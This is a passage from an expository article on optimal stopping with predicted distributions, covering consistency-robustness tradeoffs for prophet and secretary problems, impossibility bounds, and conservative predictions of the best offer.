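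Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, independently proposed a similar rule for maximizing expected value. Its middle phase uses a single threshold, set so that, if the prediction is right, one offer per sequence exceeds it on average. The searcher sets the threshold by simulating draws from the predicted distribution, so she could use past bids instead. The robustness guarantee holds even if those bids came from an unrelated market.

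With phases that end at τ1 and τ2, chosen in the same way as λ1 and λ2, Kehne and Kesselheim give the consistency as

β + e^(−τ1) − e^(−τ2),

which is 0.552 for β = 1/3. This is too high for the threshold they use. Suppose the prediction correctly includes a tiny chance of an enormous offer, so that the benchmark depends almost entirely on taking it. If it arrives at a time t after τ1, the searcher has not yet stopped with probability

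(τ1 + (m − τ1)e^(−t))/t,

where m is the smaller of t and τ2. Integrating this over t from τ1 to 1 gives 0.508. A stricter threshold, which an offer exceeds only once in two sequences on average, raises the consistency to about 0.55. A coin toss between the two extreme rules gives 0.403 for the same robustness.

For expected value too, a searcher can start to use a prediction while giving up little of her guarantee. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* shows that for any K of at least 39, a rule with a constant middle threshold has a consistency of 1/e + 1/K and a robustness of 1/e − 2/(eK²). At K = 39, the searcher gains 0.026 over 1/e if the prediction is right, and her guarantee is 0.0005 below 1/e.

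### Why no rule reaches both limits

Kehne and Kesselheim prove that when the number of offers is large, no rule can attain both a consistency of 0.745 and a robustness of 1/e, even if it adapts to everything it has seen. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, incorrectly report that Kehne and Kesselheim's method attains both.

They look at how the rule treats the first high offer to arrive before some early time ε. Let δ be the probability that it passes over this offer. In the limit of many offers, for ε up to 1/8,

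consistency ≤ 0.745 − (εδ − 15ε³/4)³/76, and

robustness ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)(δ^(δ/(1 − δ)) − δ^(1/(1 − δ))).

The first bound comes from an environment in which even a searcher who knows the distribution gets only 0.745. To get that much, she has to accept a high offer when it comes early. For the second bound, Kehne and Kesselheim make high offers more frequent than predicted and add very rare, enormous offers. When the first high offer arrives, the searcher has seen no others, so she cannot tell that high offers are more common than predicted. If δ is 0.1 and about 2.6 high offers are expected before time ε, she has stopped by then with probability 0.70 and misses any enormous offer that comes later. With ε = 0.05, her robustness is at most 0.338.

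The theorem rules out having both guarantees in full, but it gives only a weak lower bound on the sacrifice. For a rule with robustness 1/e, the bounds cap consistency only a few billionths below 0.745. The three-phase rules have consistency 0.368 at that robustness, because their middle phase disappears. Almost the whole range between these two figures is open.

Bai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the chance of picking the best offer: no rule can achieve 0.580 when the prediction is right and still guarantee 1/e when it is wrong. They consider cases where the true distribution is the predicted one cut off at an unknown maximum. If the best offer so far is 60, the smaller offers have the same distribution whether the cutoff is 100 or 1,000, so only the best offer so far helps the searcher estimate the cutoff. This makes the problem small enough for a computer to calculate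 limits on what any rule can achieve. They used 30 offers with whole-number values up to 1,024, and a prediction that gives each value k a probability proportional to 1/k.

Neither paper's algorithm checks whether the prediction is wrong. The searcher fixes her phases in advance and keeps to them, and her first and last phases protect her from a wrong prediction because they don't use it.

### A prediction that is slightly wrong

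Robustness concerns the worst possible forecast error, but most forecasts are only somewhat wrong. In the opening example, the seller loses little if the bids are still uniform but have a different maximum than forecast. The rule based on the forecast earns 1.1% less than the best rule if the true maximum is 110, and 2.7% less if it is 90.

*Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors* (Duetting and Kesselheim, 2019) studies sellers who set prices using distributions that are similar but not identical to the true ones. It derives tight bounds on the resulting loss for all the standard measures of distance between distributions. Brüstle and colleagues summarise what this implies for stopping problems with n offers between 0 and 1. If the predicted probability of an offer below any given level is wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most about nε. With ten offers and an error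 of 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.01. With 1,000 offers and the same error, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed 1.

A small error per offer can ruin a long search. In Kehne and Kesselheim's example, the prediction is that every offer is worthless. Suppose that 99% of 10,000 offers really are worthless, while the other 1% come from an environment in which a searcher without a prior can secure little more than 1/e. The predicted probability of any event is wrong by at most one percentage point, yet the prediction contains no information about the 100 or so offers that matter. In general, with n offers, an error of order 1/n per offer is enough to make a prediction almost useless, because the benchmark can depend entirely on offers that appear only a few times in the sequence.

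A searcher should therefore judge a forecast by how accurate it is in the upper tail. A forecast that is accurate to within one percentage point everywhere may work well for ten offers but be useless for 10,000.

### Predicting the best offer

A forecast may instead concern the best offer that will actually come. In Brüstle and colleagues' model, the offers come in a fixed order, and the searcher knows the distribution of each, which may differ from offer to offer. She also receives a prediction of the best offer's value, M, that is never higher than M and never lower than αM. Brüstle and colleagues call such a prediction conservative. It is accurate when α is near 1 and may be useless when α = 0.

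Their rule accepts the first offer that reaches both the prediction and a base threshold calculated from the distributions. If she knows α, the right base threshold guarantees a share

1/(2 − α)

of the expected best offer, and no rule guarantees more. This rises from 1/2 without a useful prediction to 1 with a perfect one. At α = 0.8 it is 0.83.

If the searcher does not know α, she can follow Brüstle and colleagues and set the base threshold so that sequences whose best offer reaches it account for three quarters of the expected best offer. This guarantees at least 1/2 + α³/4, which is 0.63 at α = 0.8, 3/4 when the prediction is perfect, and the usual one half when it is useless.

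No rule can guarantee that half and also guarantee more than 3/4 of the benchmark when the prediction is perfect. Suppose the first offer is worth 1 and the second is worth 110 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The benchmark, the expected best offer, is 2.09, and always waiting for the second offer earns 1.10 on average. If the prediction is 1 and is perfect, the searcher should take the first offer, but if the prediction is useless, always taking the first offer earns less than half the benchmark. To guarantee half, she can take it with probability at most 0.55. With a perfect prediction she then earns 1.64 on average, or 79% of the benchmark, and this share falls towards 75% as the second offer becomes rarer and larger.

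These guarantees hold only if the prediction is not too high. If it can exceed the best offer by up to 20%, dividing it by 1.2 gives a slightly weaker guarantee. But if the searcher receives a prediction for each offer, and any of them can be wrong in either direction, the consistency and robustness of a rule add up to at most 1. A searcher who keeps her usual guarantee of one half then gains nothing from correct predictions, and a coin toss between trusting the predictions and ignoring them is as good as any rule.

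Kehne and Kesselheim point out that no rule has a robustness above the order of 1/n if the offers have different distributions, come in a fixed order and may not follow the predicted distributions at all. The three-phase rules avoid this limit because their offers all come from one distribution, so records provide a fallback that works without any prior. In 2020 Antonios Antoniadis and three colleagues studied an intermediate case, a secretary problem with a prediction of the best value that may be too high or too low. They obtained more than 1/e with an accurate prediction and less with an inaccurate one.

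### The choice that remains

A searcher with a predicted prior loses much less by compromising between the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. If she wants the best offer and guarantees herself a 0.333 probability of getting it, she gives up less than a tenth of what the cutoff rule guarantees and keeps more than half of the benefit of a correct prediction. But the theory does not determine which guarantee she should choose.

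Her choice of guarantee implies how much she trusts the prediction. Suppose she believes that the prediction is correct with probability p, and that if it is wrong she will face the worst case for her rule. Among Bai and colleagues' rules, a guarantee of 0.333 is best at p = 0.45, 0.25 at 0.73, 0.2 at 0.80 and 0.1 at 0.88. A small move away from either extreme loses little in one case and gains much more in the other, so neither extreme is best unless she is certain that the prediction is right or certain that it is wrong.

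A Bayesian would object to the assumption about the worst case. If she doubts only the forecast's scale, she can estimate it from the first offers, a step the three-phase rules do not include. Even without a prior on the scale, a seller who expected bids of at most 100 and sees only bids above 1,000 knows well before time 0.220 that the forecast is wrong. She could then wait until time 0.368 before accepting a record, which would raise her guarantee from 0.333 to 0.368 in that environment. Bai and colleagues leave rules that adjust their thresholds in this way to future work. The impossibility results show that such learning cannot always restore the full guarantee, because in the hardest environments the evidence against the forecast comes too late.
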